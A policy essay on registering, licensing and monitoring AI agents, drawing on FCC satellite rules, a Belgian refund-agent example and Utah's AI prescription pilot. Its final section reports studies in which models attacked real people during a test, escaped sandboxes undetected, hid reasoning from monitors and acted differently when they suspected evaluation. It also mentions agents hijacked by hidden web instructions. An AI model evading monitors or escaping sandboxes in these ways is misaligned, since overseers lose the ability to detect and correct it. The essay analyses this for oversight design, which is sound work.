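A register of agents has to define what counts as one entry. Listing models would keep it short, but the same model can power a bank's fraud checks and a teenager's homework helper. Listing running instances would make it too long. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one user's chat session, and on its definition even asking for a second version of an answer creates a new instance. Accounts are easier to count because developers bill by account, but the agents on one account may do quite different jobs, and an account's access keys don't let anyone recognise the same agent at a different service.

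In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI visits the user's home because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the route.

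The agents in this story are hard to count. The copies begin identical and then receive different tasks. Agents from different companies can merge their work so closely that they behave as one. A long-running agent can also have its model, instructions and memory replaced one by one until nothing of the original remains. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity the law might want. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right unit. To provide both, they propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. They expect the AI systems in charge to guard the company's money from others with different goals, and expect badly organised A-corps to go broke, so that each surviving A-corp would act as a single agent.

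That is a prediction about an economy that doesn't exist yet. Arbel and colleagues reasonably argue for attempting it because owners often cannot foresee what their agents will do, so penalties on owners alone will deter only some of the harm. But supervision modeled on Article VI applies to companies, and thin identity is enough for that.

The most practical unit to register is probably the deployment, meaning one deployer using one agent system for a stated purpose with a stated set of tools and permissions. Most instances of an agent are too short-lived to be worth registering one by one, but the deployer could log them and show the log on request. Part 100 has a similar arrangement for ground stations: one nationwide licence covers many stations with the same characteristics, and the company registers each new site.

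### How many there are

No government has a count of deployments. The nearest thing is a count of tools by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Most public tools for agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting an agent to outside software, and developers publish them in packages called servers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found 177,436 public MCP tools in February 2026, up from about 4,900 in January 2025. Over 16 months, the share of downloads going to tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65%. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

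These figures are useful as an early warning, and the institute has worked with the Bank of England on this kind of monitoring. They are much less useful for tracking who is doing what. Stein counted only published tools and had download data for just 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A download also doesn't mean that an agent used the tool. The study recorded the contents of each server only once, so it would miss a server later gaining a payment function, the kind of change a supervisor most needs to know about. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools on demand. That may happen soon, since 62% of the new servers in February 2026 already showed signs of AI help.

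Deployers cannot always supply the missing information, because they may not know which agents their own staff are running. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates software that searches company computers for unapproved agents. The catalogue tested in the paper covered only the configuration files in each user's profile, so it missed tool servers that a programmer had set up inside a project folder. An honest company could therefore send a supervisor an incomplete list of its agents.

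### How an agent could identify itself

If supervisors cannot find every agent by searching, agents could carry identification, as aircraft carry tail numbers. Chan and colleagues propose that the company that runs the system for its users, often the developer, issue a two-part identifier. The first part names the system and the second names the instance. The first part has to change if the underlying model changes or someone trains it further. Where the company can detect that one agent has started another, it links their identifiers, so an investigator can trace a scam call back to the agent that ordered it.

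The identifier leads to information about the agent, such as the system's documentation and its past incidents. Other proposals focus on authority. GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, wants each agent that makes payments to be tied to a verified organisation (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*). Arbel and colleagues propose a public register of each agent's owner, cryptographic keys and limits of authority, for instance that it may make commitments of up to $10,000 until a set date.

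The agent signs a request with a private key. The shop or bank that receives it looks up the matching public key, confirms the signature, and checks that the permission covers this action and has not expired. Browsers verify websites in a similar way, and Arbel and colleagues expect the check to take milliseconds. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the agent's identifier is a mathematical fingerprint of its public key, so nobody can simply choose another agent's identifier.

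A valid signature does not prove that an agent's request is legitimate. Special hardware can prove that the agent is running particular, unmodified code, but *AI Identity* (2026) points out that it cannot show that the agent's intent was legitimate. An agent hijacked by hidden instructions in a web page will go on signing its requests correctly. Cheap registration proves even less. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examines a blockchain registry where anyone can enter an agent. The reviews that should tell good agents from bad were also cheap to produce, and they came from only 21,872 addresses, 7% of the number that had registered agents.

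Proposals agree less on how to treat agents that carry no identifier. Chan and colleagues would let these agents use services, but more slowly, and would require identifiers only where the stakes are high, as with large payments. They leave open how people who run their own agents would get an identifier. The ATI design blocks all unidentified agents. In simulation, an attacker without credentials failed 20% of the time when there was no defence, because the model itself sometimes refused, and failed every time once the system required a key. The second result follows almost directly from the design, and it applies only to agents that come through the entry point where keys are checked.

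*Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital (Loosemore, 2026), warns that many agents will not identify themselves. An agent can work inside a customer's own browser, where it looks like the customer. Loosemore would therefore also safeguard the action itself, with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. Arbel and colleagues want a law requiring agents to register and businesses to check them, because some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Loosemore's safeguards would still be necessary under such a law, since they work when identification fails.

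Governments have started with narrower schemes. In June 2026, China issued its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives each agent a "digital ID card" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). Estonia's government proposed an "agent code" in a shared register, linked to the person the agent acts for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the first plan allowed companies and individuals to register several agents each, but the government has cut it back to one agent per individual for now. The reduced plan leaves out companies, whose agents are likely to matter most to a supervisor.

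Privacy is a real objection to all these schemes. An agent that works for someone for months under one identifier leaves a trail that advertisers or governments could follow. Arbel and colleagues suggest copying the credit card system, where the shop sees that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is. A supervisor could similarly hold the names and release them only through a legal process.

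### Changes that could void a permission

Even when it is known who runs an agent, an old permission may no longer fit it. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This means a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

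| Change | Why the old permission may not fit | Is it a substantial modification of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tests of the old model may no longer hold | Yes, if the provider did not plan it and it affects compliance |
| New tools | An agent that could only read can now act | Yes, if unplanned and they affect compliance or change the purpose |
| Wider access | The same mistake can reach more data or money | Only if unplanned and compliance suffers |
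| New deployer | Other people now give the instructions and watch the results | Not by itself |
| Sub-agents | Work passes to systems that nobody assessed | Unclear, because the definition concerns changes to one system |

The test doesn't say whether a new deployer calls for a fresh assessment, whereas Austria's rule treats a change of operator as reason enough for one. The test also depends heavily on the provider, which carries out the assessment itself for most high-risk uses. A provider that describes its future updates broadly enough can make most of them "foreseen". Part 25 also lets operators make some changes without approval, but the FCC decides which ones. Gardhouse and colleagues trace the wider problem to the Act's assumption that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards.

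Suppose a furniture retailer in Belgium has an agent that looks up orders and answers customers' questions. Under the AI Act, customers have to know they are talking to an AI system, but customer service is not a high-risk use, so the retailer doesn't register the agent with anyone. Under rules like those for satellites, the retailer would send the supervisor one entry listing the retailer's name and a contact, the agent's purpose, the developer and model version, and the tools and accounts the agent can use.

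In spring the retailer lets the agent pay refunds of up to €200. Paying refunds is not a high-risk use either, so the rules on substantial modification don't apply and no AI authority hears about the change. The identifier that Chan and colleagues propose could stay the same, since the model has not changed. Satellite-style rules would require fresh approval before the agent makes its first payment, because the original permission only covered looking things up and talking. The retailer would show the supervisor how the agent deals with customers who lie about broken sofas. It would also notify its payment company, which could enforce the €200 cap from outside the agent. If the original permission had already allowed refunds up to that amount, the retailer would only have to notify the supervisor.

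In autumn the developer replaces the underlying model. If the new model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the developer must notify the European Commission, but that notice doesn't cover the retailer's agent. The retailer might learn of the change from the developer, or might miss it if its software automatically uses the latest version. Documentation can also be out of date. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

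Under satellite-style rules, the developer would warn its deployers before the switch, and the retailer would pass the new version number to the supervisor. That notice would be enough for the agent to keep answering questions. But the tests that justified letting it handle refunds were run on the old model, so the retailer should turn refunds off, repeat the tests and send in the results. It should need new approval only if the new model does worse or can do things the old one could not. Requiring approval for every new model would be simpler, but it would keep companies on old models that may be less safe.

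Even this may be more trouble than it is worth for an agent that issues €200 refunds, and a sensible threshold might exempt it. The same work would seem modest for an agent that pays suppliers' invoices of €50,000. Any entry needs to name a new responsible party before the retailer sells the business, and someone has to close it if the retailer goes bankrupt. Otherwise the agent may become an "orphaned agent", one that still runs or holds working credentials although nobody is responsible for it.

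## Write conditions that still bind after approval

A supervisor can learn from a register who runs an agent and what it is for, but the limits on what the agent may do have to come from the conditions of its permission. "Pay no refund above €200" is a much better condition than "Operate safely", because anyone with access to the payment records can check it, while the company and the supervisor can argue indefinitely about whether the company has operated safely.

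When the FCC adopted part 100 on 22 July 2026, it kept most of its technical and operating rules for satellites but rebuilt its licensing process. Companies now want to operate "hundreds of thousands of satellites" (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*), and the old process could not keep up. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) promised to "massively accelerate" licensing. Most of its choices save time, but several also reduce what the agency can do once a satellite is in orbit.

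### Speed now, leverage later

Under part 25, applicants described much of their system in technical narratives. The FCC complained that the narratives took "extraordinary staff time" to read, partly because they followed no standard format. Part 100 replaces most of them with certifications, which are yes-or-no answers to fixed questions. An applicant for a low-orbit fleet certifies, for example, that each satellite has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object during its time in orbit. It also certifies that any debris surviving reentry has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone on the ground. It must calculate both figures with NASA's software or a more accurate tool.

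An applicant that cannot answer yes may still get a licence. If its satellites are smaller than 10 centimetres, it explains how others will track them. If it wants to depart from a rule, it asks for a waiver and gives reasons. But the FCC's staff lose the chance to notice, while reading a narrative, a problem that no question covers. Some narrative remains, because applicants must still file a plan for limiting debris.

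The FCC made up for some of this by turning statements in the application into operating duties. Applicants used to certify that they would respond to collision warnings. Part 100 now requires operators to take "all possible steps" to assess and reduce the risk when a warning arrives. Operators must also follow the debris plans they filed, so an operator that ignores its plan breaks a rule, and the FCC doesn't have to prove that the original statement was false.

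But somebody has to find out that the operator has ignored its plan. Two commenters, Howard and Stilwell, suggested periodic or random checks of certifications after the grant. The FCC refused, citing "unnecessary administrative burdens" for companies and its own staff, although it had written in the same order that certifications only work if it can deal credibly with false ones. This seems to be the weakest part of the design, because the agency saved a lot of staff time before approval and committed none of it to checking certifications afterwards.

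Part 100 presumes that an application serves the public interest if it complies with the rules, so companies can spend heavily on a system with some confidence of getting a licence. Carr said the new rules would end "guessing games and hidden requirements". The FCC also had a legal reason for the presumption, the same limit on its statutory powers that it cited when it licensed Earendil-1. Perry and Goel (2026), in *Ground Control to Major Reform*, call the agency's admission of this limit "a rare concession". In practice, the FCC has less room to add a condition for a risk that its rules don't mention.

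The FCC lists seven exceptions to the presumption, situations that may need a closer look, including waiver requests, foreign ownership and the use of frequencies that the government also uses. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, objected a week before the vote that nearly every application would fall under at least one of them. It called the result "default to meh" instead of the promised "default to yes", and it wanted applicants to be able to show that an exception should not apply to them. The FCC kept all seven but softened its explanation of one. It had said that the operations concerned "cannot be presumed" to serve the public interest, and it now says that they "may need targeted review". It also argued that the categories only show which parts of an application need attention.

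TechFreedom's objection is about delay, but it matters more to a supervisor that the presumption also covers renewals and modifications. Operators need something from the regulator again at those points, so they are the easiest times to demand better behaviour. The FCC did make one useful exception, under which an applicant with a history of "anomalous events" or of breaking the rules loses the presumption and has to show that its application serves the public interest. This gives operators a good incentive to behave well, provided someone has recorded their history.

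### Conditional grants, long licences and shrinking bonds

A conditional grant gives a company its licence before it has met every requirement. The FCC will use such grants when a company still has to agree on shared frequencies with government or commercial users, or when it has not finished its debris plan. A company with an unfinished debris plan must certify that the finished satellites will meet all the standard debris criteria. It must then file the plan at least six months before engineers attach a satellite to a rocket. This lets the company hold a licence while it looks for investors and finishes the design.

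NASA worried that debris information would arrive when the design was almost complete and harder to change, and suggested allowing conditional grants only by waiver. The FCC replied that it can refuse any request for a conditional grant, that six months is longer than some of its current reviews, and that the company bears the risk of a bad plan. The company also gains no time from the grant, because its deadlines for putting satellites into orbit run from the date of the conditional grant, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)*.

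The FCC's explanation of its rule doesn't match the rule's text. In the explanation, the company may not begin operating until the agency has "reviewed and expressly approved" the plan. The rule, in the order's appendix, only bars launch and operation until the company "provides" one. An inadequate plan can still end the grant automatically, so the company can't file just anything. But if the FCC never responds, the satellite must stay on the ground under the explanation's wording, while the rule's wording might allow it to launch. Anyone drafting a condition for an agent should decide whether the company only has to file a document or must also wait for an answer.

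Licences will also last longer, by default 20 years from the date of the grant. The default used to be 15 years for most satellites, counted from when they were in orbit and working as authorised, and six years for small ones. TechFreedom and the satellite maker Astranis warned that longer terms for geostationary satellites (those that stay above one point on the equator) could produce "zombie sats", old satellites that no longer respond. The FCC answered that it already extended most such licences to 20 years, that operators retire satellites for engineering reasons, and that annual fees encourage them to remove dead ones. The argument about fees is weak, because an operator cannot remove a satellite that has stopped responding. Under the old rules, an operator that wanted to extend a licence from 15 years to 20 had to apply and supply information. The FCC has abolished that procedure, which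 saves paperwork but removes a scheduled review of ageing satellites.

For fleets in low orbit, the long term could also mean that one licence covers several generations of hardware. An operator can replace satellites without new approval, up to the authorised number, as long as the change is not major, and the replacements no longer have to be technically identical. The FCC can still choose a shorter term, as it did when it gave Earendil-1 two years.

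The bonds changed most. A surety bond is a guarantee from an insurer or similar company that the government will get paid if the licence holder defaults. Part 25 required one from every satellite licensee, to discourage companies from reserving frequencies for systems they might never build. Part 100 requires a bond only from operators of non-geostationary fleets that choose to join a "processing round". This is an annual application window, and companies that apply in the same window share frequencies on equal terms and get some protection from later arrivals. The amount is

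B = $10,000,000 − $10,000,000 × D / (0.9 × A),

where A is the number of satellites authorised and D the number deployed. A company with permission for 1,000 satellites starts with a bond of $10 million. It needs $5 million after deploying 450 satellites and nothing after 900.

The old bond for such fleets rose from $1 million to $5 million over about six years. The FCC thinks a large initial bond better deters speculative applications, and that reducing it over time rewards companies for building quickly. It chose a flat amount after Amazon calculated that the original proposal would require a $135 million bond for a system of 15,000 satellites. Small operators had complained that any bond ties up money they need. SES, a large satellite operator, argued for keeping bonds on geostationary satellites, because without them a company that missed its launch deadline would block a position others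 could use and face little penalty. The FCC kept the five-year deadline for these satellites but dropped the bond.

This may be a sensible way to ration frequencies, but it gives the FCC almost no influence over how a company behaves in orbit. The bond covers a failure to build, and it shrinks as the fleet that needs supervising grows. A bond for AI agents would have to rise as a deployer gives its agents more money or access, and the deployer would have to stand to lose part of it for breaking a condition.

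### Design, conduct and outcome

Licence conditions can cover design (what a company builds), conduct (how it behaves) or outcome (what happens as a result). Part 100 contains all three kinds, and some are much easier to check after launch than others.

| Requirement in part 100 | Type | Can anyone check it after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites carry a distinctive radio marker | Design | Yes, by listening for it |
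| The operator can remove stored energy at the end of the mission | Design | Hardly, until the operator tries |
| A geostationary satellite stays within 0.05° of its assigned longitude | Conduct | Yes, by tracking it |
| The operator takes "all possible steps" after a collision warning | Conduct | Partly, since others can see a manoeuvre but not the decision behind it |
| A contact who can make decisions about collisions is available at all hours | Conduct | Yes, by calling |
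| A fleet from a later round, without an agreement, costs an earlier one at most 3% of its data throughput | Outcome | In principle, if the earlier operator measures the loss |

The company certifies a calculation about the satellite's design to meet the limit on casualties from falling debris, even though the limit looks like an outcome condition. Nobody will ever observe enough re-entries of one type of satellite to confirm a risk of 1 in 10,000. A regulator can check the calculation before launch but can do little afterwards except check it again.

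A supervisor could inspect an agent's permissions and instructions on any working day, whereas nobody can open up a satellite in orbit. But the deployer can change those permissions and instructions just as often, so a design condition on an agent has to apply continuously, while a satellite's size needs checking only once.

Outcome conditions let companies choose their own methods, which is attractive when the technology changes quickly. But by the time the supervisor can check the outcome, the harm has usually happened. Outcome conditions therefore suit frequent mistakes that cost little, such as small wrong refunds, while conditions on design and conduct are safer for mistakes that nobody can undo.

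### Six conditions for the refund agent

The Belgian furniture retailer's agent, which answers customers and pays refunds of up to €200, is simple enough to show what a set of conditions might look like. Some such conditions already exist in law or official guidance. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) and an older catalogue of security controls, written for federal agencies, that many companies also use.

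| Subject | Draft condition | Already in law or guidance | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and systems | The agent may look up orders, answer customers and pay refunds. It may use the order database, the chat window and the refund function, and nothing else. | EU: deployers follow the provider's instructions for use. Singapore: limit the agent's tools. NIST: document the intended scope. | A closed list that a supervisor can enforce |
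| Spending and access | No refund exceeds €200, and refunds total at most €3,000 a day. The payment company enforces both limits. The agent can read customer records but not change them. | Singapore: limit access to tools and data. NIST: give no more access than the task needs. | Spending caps as a condition of permission |
| Human approval | An employee approves a refund before payment if it is the customer's second in 30 days or would go to a new account. | EU: people can oversee and stop the system. Singapore: set points at which a person must approve. | A binding list of agent actions that need approval |
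| Logs | The retailer keeps every instruction, action and approval for 12 months, where the agent cannot alter them. | EU: at least six months. NIST: protect logs and keep them for a period the organisation sets. | A fixed period for agents outside high-risk uses |
| Responsible person | One named employee can switch the agent off, and a deputy covers absences. The retailer reports any change within ten days. | EU: assign oversight to competent people with authority. Singapore and NIST: make responsibilities clear. | Giving the supervisor that person's name |
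| Review date | The permission ends after 12 months unless the supervisor renews it. | EU: certificates from outside assessors last at most four or five years. NIST: plan periodic reviews. | A permission to run an agent that expires |

Few of the entries in the column on existing law and guidance would bind this retailer. The AI Act's duties in the table would not apply to it even once they take effect, because refunds are not a high-risk use. The guidance from Singapore and NIST is voluntary for a private company. At the end of 2026, the retailer would therefore adopt most of these conditions only if it wanted to or if a business partner insisted.

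The spending limits are probably the strongest conditions, because the payment company can enforce them even if the agent misbehaves or the retailer loses interest. The daily limit matters as much as the limit per refund, because without it an agent fooled by a fraudster could pay €190 a hundred times. The list of permitted systems is nearly as strong if the retailer gives the agent no passwords to other systems, but much weaker if it is only an instruction, which a customer might persuade the agent to ignore.

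Human approval is harder to specify. An employee who approves 300 refunds in an hour without reading them has complied with the condition as written. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Its requirement that two people confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and has exceptions. The retailer's log should at least record how long each approval took and how often employees refused. If nobody has refused a refund in six months, the supervisor should find out whether the agent makes very few mistakes or the approvals fail to catch them.

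The ten-day deadline for reporting a new contact comes from the FCC. It had proposed 48 hours for satellite operators but extended the deadline after companies pointed out that two days could fall on a weekend. Ten days is a long time for an agent that can make thousands of payments a day, so the draft also requires a deputy.

A supervisor facing thousands of retailers could also borrow the FCC's presumption. It would quickly approve a company that accepts all six standard conditions, and ask one that wants a higher limit or another tool to explain why. That would be a reasonable use of certifications if the supervisor spent some of the time saved reading logs. The 20-year term would be far too long for agents. Even 12 months is generous, because the model behind an agent may change several times in a year.

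### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying conditions that loosen with experience. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Under the terms reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and after that checks a weekly sample.

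The short list is a design condition, and the reviews are conditions on conduct. The change after the 100th patient matters because the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it, and can only discover it afterwards.

A record of 100 patients without an error is still reasonably compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. If the AI makes a mistake in a fraction p of cases, and cases are independent, meaning that a mistake with one patient doesn't change the chance of a mistake with the next, then the chance of seeing no mistakes in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, known as the 95% upper bound. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

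After 100 cases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. If the true error rate were above 3%, fewer than one in twenty runs of 100 patients would be free of errors. The AI's true error rate may be far lower, but 100 cases are too few to show it. A single mistake among the first 100 patients would raise the bound to about 4.7%, so a condition of this kind should also specify how many mistakes stop the company from moving to the next stage.

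The weekly sample is much less sensitive. Suppose the true error rate is 0.5%, which a clean record of 500 cannot rule out, and the physician checks 50 random cases a week. The chance of finding at least one mistake in a given week is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. It would take 12 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the AI treated 1,000 patients a week, it would have written about 60 wrong prescriptions by then.

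These figures depend on assumptions that are probably too kind to the AI:

- **The physician notices every mistake.** If the physician misses half of them, the true error rate could be twice the bound, or 6% after 100 clean cases and 1.2% after 500. A physician who sees only the photographs and answers that the AI saw may well miss the same things.
- **Mistakes are independent.** An AI that misreads one kind of rash will probably misread it every time. If no patient among the first 500 has that rash, the clean record shows nothing about it.
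- **Later patients resemble earlier ones.** Some common acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 10 of the first 500 patients are pregnant, a clean record among them gives a bound of about 26% for that group (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few cases).
- **The AI stays the same.** If the company changes the model after the 300th patient, only the last 200 cases count as evidence about the new one, and the bound rises from 0.6% to 1.5%.

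The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, though a cream that causes a severe reaction is much worse than one that does nothing. To show that severe reactions happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the company would need about 30,000 patients without one. A pilot of this size can't show that, so protection against the worst mistakes has to come mainly from the short list of permitted treatments. If Utah later adds stronger drugs to the list, the clean record with creams will be weak evidence of how safely the AI prescribes them.

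## Watch conduct while the agent is working

A €200 limit on refunds is only useful if someone notices when the agent breaks it. Space regulators have mostly relied on occasional reports to check whether companies meet their license conditions. The nearest thing they have to continuous supervision is a new duty in the FCC's part 100 for satellite operators to share ephemeris data, which give a satellite's current position and predicted path.

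### What satellite operators send

Operators send the data to a provider of "space situational awareness", a company or public body that tracks objects in orbit and warns when two of them may collide. The FCC reported that no commenter flatly opposed the idea. Its order requires "timely" filing but sets no firm interval. For now the agency only encourages operators to send data every eight hours for satellites in or passing through low orbit (below 2,000 kilometres) and every 24 hours for higher ones. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about five times in eight hours, and many can fire their thrusters at any point during that time.

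One company, Manifest Space, proposed an update every second for everything below 4,000 kilometres. The FCC expected some operators to struggle with that, and no other commenter supported it. The agency encourages but does not require operators to share how uncertain their predictions are and to report when a satellite cannot manoeuvre or its collision avoidance is not working. It left its Space Bureau to decide which providers qualify and how often operators must report. According to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026), the order takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, and some sections must also wait for a review by the White House budget office. There is therefore little experience yet of how well the duty works.

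Ephemeris data show where a satellite is but not what it is doing. An astronomer could use Earendil-1's data to work out when the mirror will pass over an observatory, but not where the mirror will point. The data may not even show why a satellite moved. The FCC gave this as one reason for also requiring operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit to file a safety report twice a year. Each report gives the number of close approaches, re-entries and satellites taken out of service. NASA wanted the reports to also cover debris releases, disposal and the quality of the shared ephemeris data. The FCC declined for the time being because of the extra work for companies, and asked for more comments.

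A supervisor of AI agents could in principle see far more than this, because software can record every step an agent takes. But the supervisor would depend on the developer and the deployer for those records.

### What each kind of monitoring can see

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. For an agent, that evidence comes from action logs, automated monitors, the model's written reasoning and human reviewers.

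An action log records each tool the agent used, what it sent and what came back. The furniture retailer's log would show that the refund agent paid €190 to a new account at three in the morning, and whether an employee had approved it. It would not show why the agent paid, or anything the agent did through a tool not connected to the log. The retailer holds this log, the payment company has its own record of payments, and the developer may have a record of the model's inputs and outputs. Comparing them is a good check, because a refund in the payment company's record but not in the retailer's log needs explaining.

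Automated monitors read the log as it grows and can stop an action before it happens. Some are simple rules, such as the refund limit. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies now also commonly use a second AI model as the monitor. This model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. It can recognise suspicious behaviour that no rule mentions, and it works at the agent's speed. It is weaker when each step looks ordinary and only the combination is harmful, and it can't review an agent that nobody has connected to it. The developer, the deployer or a security firm may run the monitor, and whoever runs it holds the alerts.

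The written reasoning is the most revealing evidence, because a plan can appear there before the agent acts on it. Many models work through a problem in ordinary language, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, recommended that developers monitor this text, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and might not last. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer can replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, does the job equally well and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run.

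Reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the written justification could have let the attack through. Access is also a problem, because the developer holds the full reasoning and a deployer may see only a summary or nothing.

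Human reviewers know things that no log contains, for example that a customer phoned yesterday about the same sofa. They can prevent harm only if they review an action before it happens, as with Utah's acne prescriptions. Reviewers are slow and expensive, and they get tired. They mostly see what the agent or the monitor shows them. The deployer usually holds the record of the reviewers' decisions.

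### Evidence that monitoring is getting harder

UK AISI tests many of the most capable models before release. On 2 December it warned, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than its researchers had expected in May, when Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight might erode. The main figures appear in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), by 凤凰网科技 on the Chinese news site Ifeng.

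When a model finishes a task without writing down its reasoning, a monitor has no reasoning to read. To measure how much models can do this way, the researchers gave them maths problems to solve with no written steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model they had tested before got past problems that would take about six. Both figures are estimates, and maths may not be typical, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider set of tasks, found a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

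The researchers also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The result shows what models can do when explicitly instructed, but the institute has no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, models tried to get out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model in the study, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

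The 45% figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). The tested version was also unreleased, and Anthropic had switched off its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, deployers are most likely to have a monitor that sees only actions, so the rise from earlier models matters more to a supervisor than the exact percentage.

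There is also new evidence that models change their behaviour under observation. In 96% of its runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

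OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how four parts of building a model affect two stand-ins for monitorability. One is the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and the other is "controllability", or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, are also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, can raise controllability, and so can training on text that other models wrote. The paper calls both stand-ins imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

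This is awkward for a supervisor because developers want low perplexity for ordinary commercial reasons, so a company could make its models harder to monitor merely by making them better. The blogger draganover collected evidence of the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), and asks all the leading developers to publish how perplexity and monitorability change together, as OpenAI has done.

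As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented low controllability as a reassuring limitation. By the autumn, according to the news site Forkast, the controllability score had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for its successor, Astra, at equal lengths of reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for the older model. OpenAI says in Astra's system card, the model's safety document, that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. But in a post quoted by The Stack, Tomek Korbak, then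 a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

Developers may be able to recover some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method does not need a monitor to do the scoring, which matters because a model trained against a monitor may learn to fool it. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, each of which had become harder to monitor for a different reason. This is encouraging, but researchers had made those models harder to monitor on purpose, and a model that no longer needs to write down its reasoning may be a harder case.

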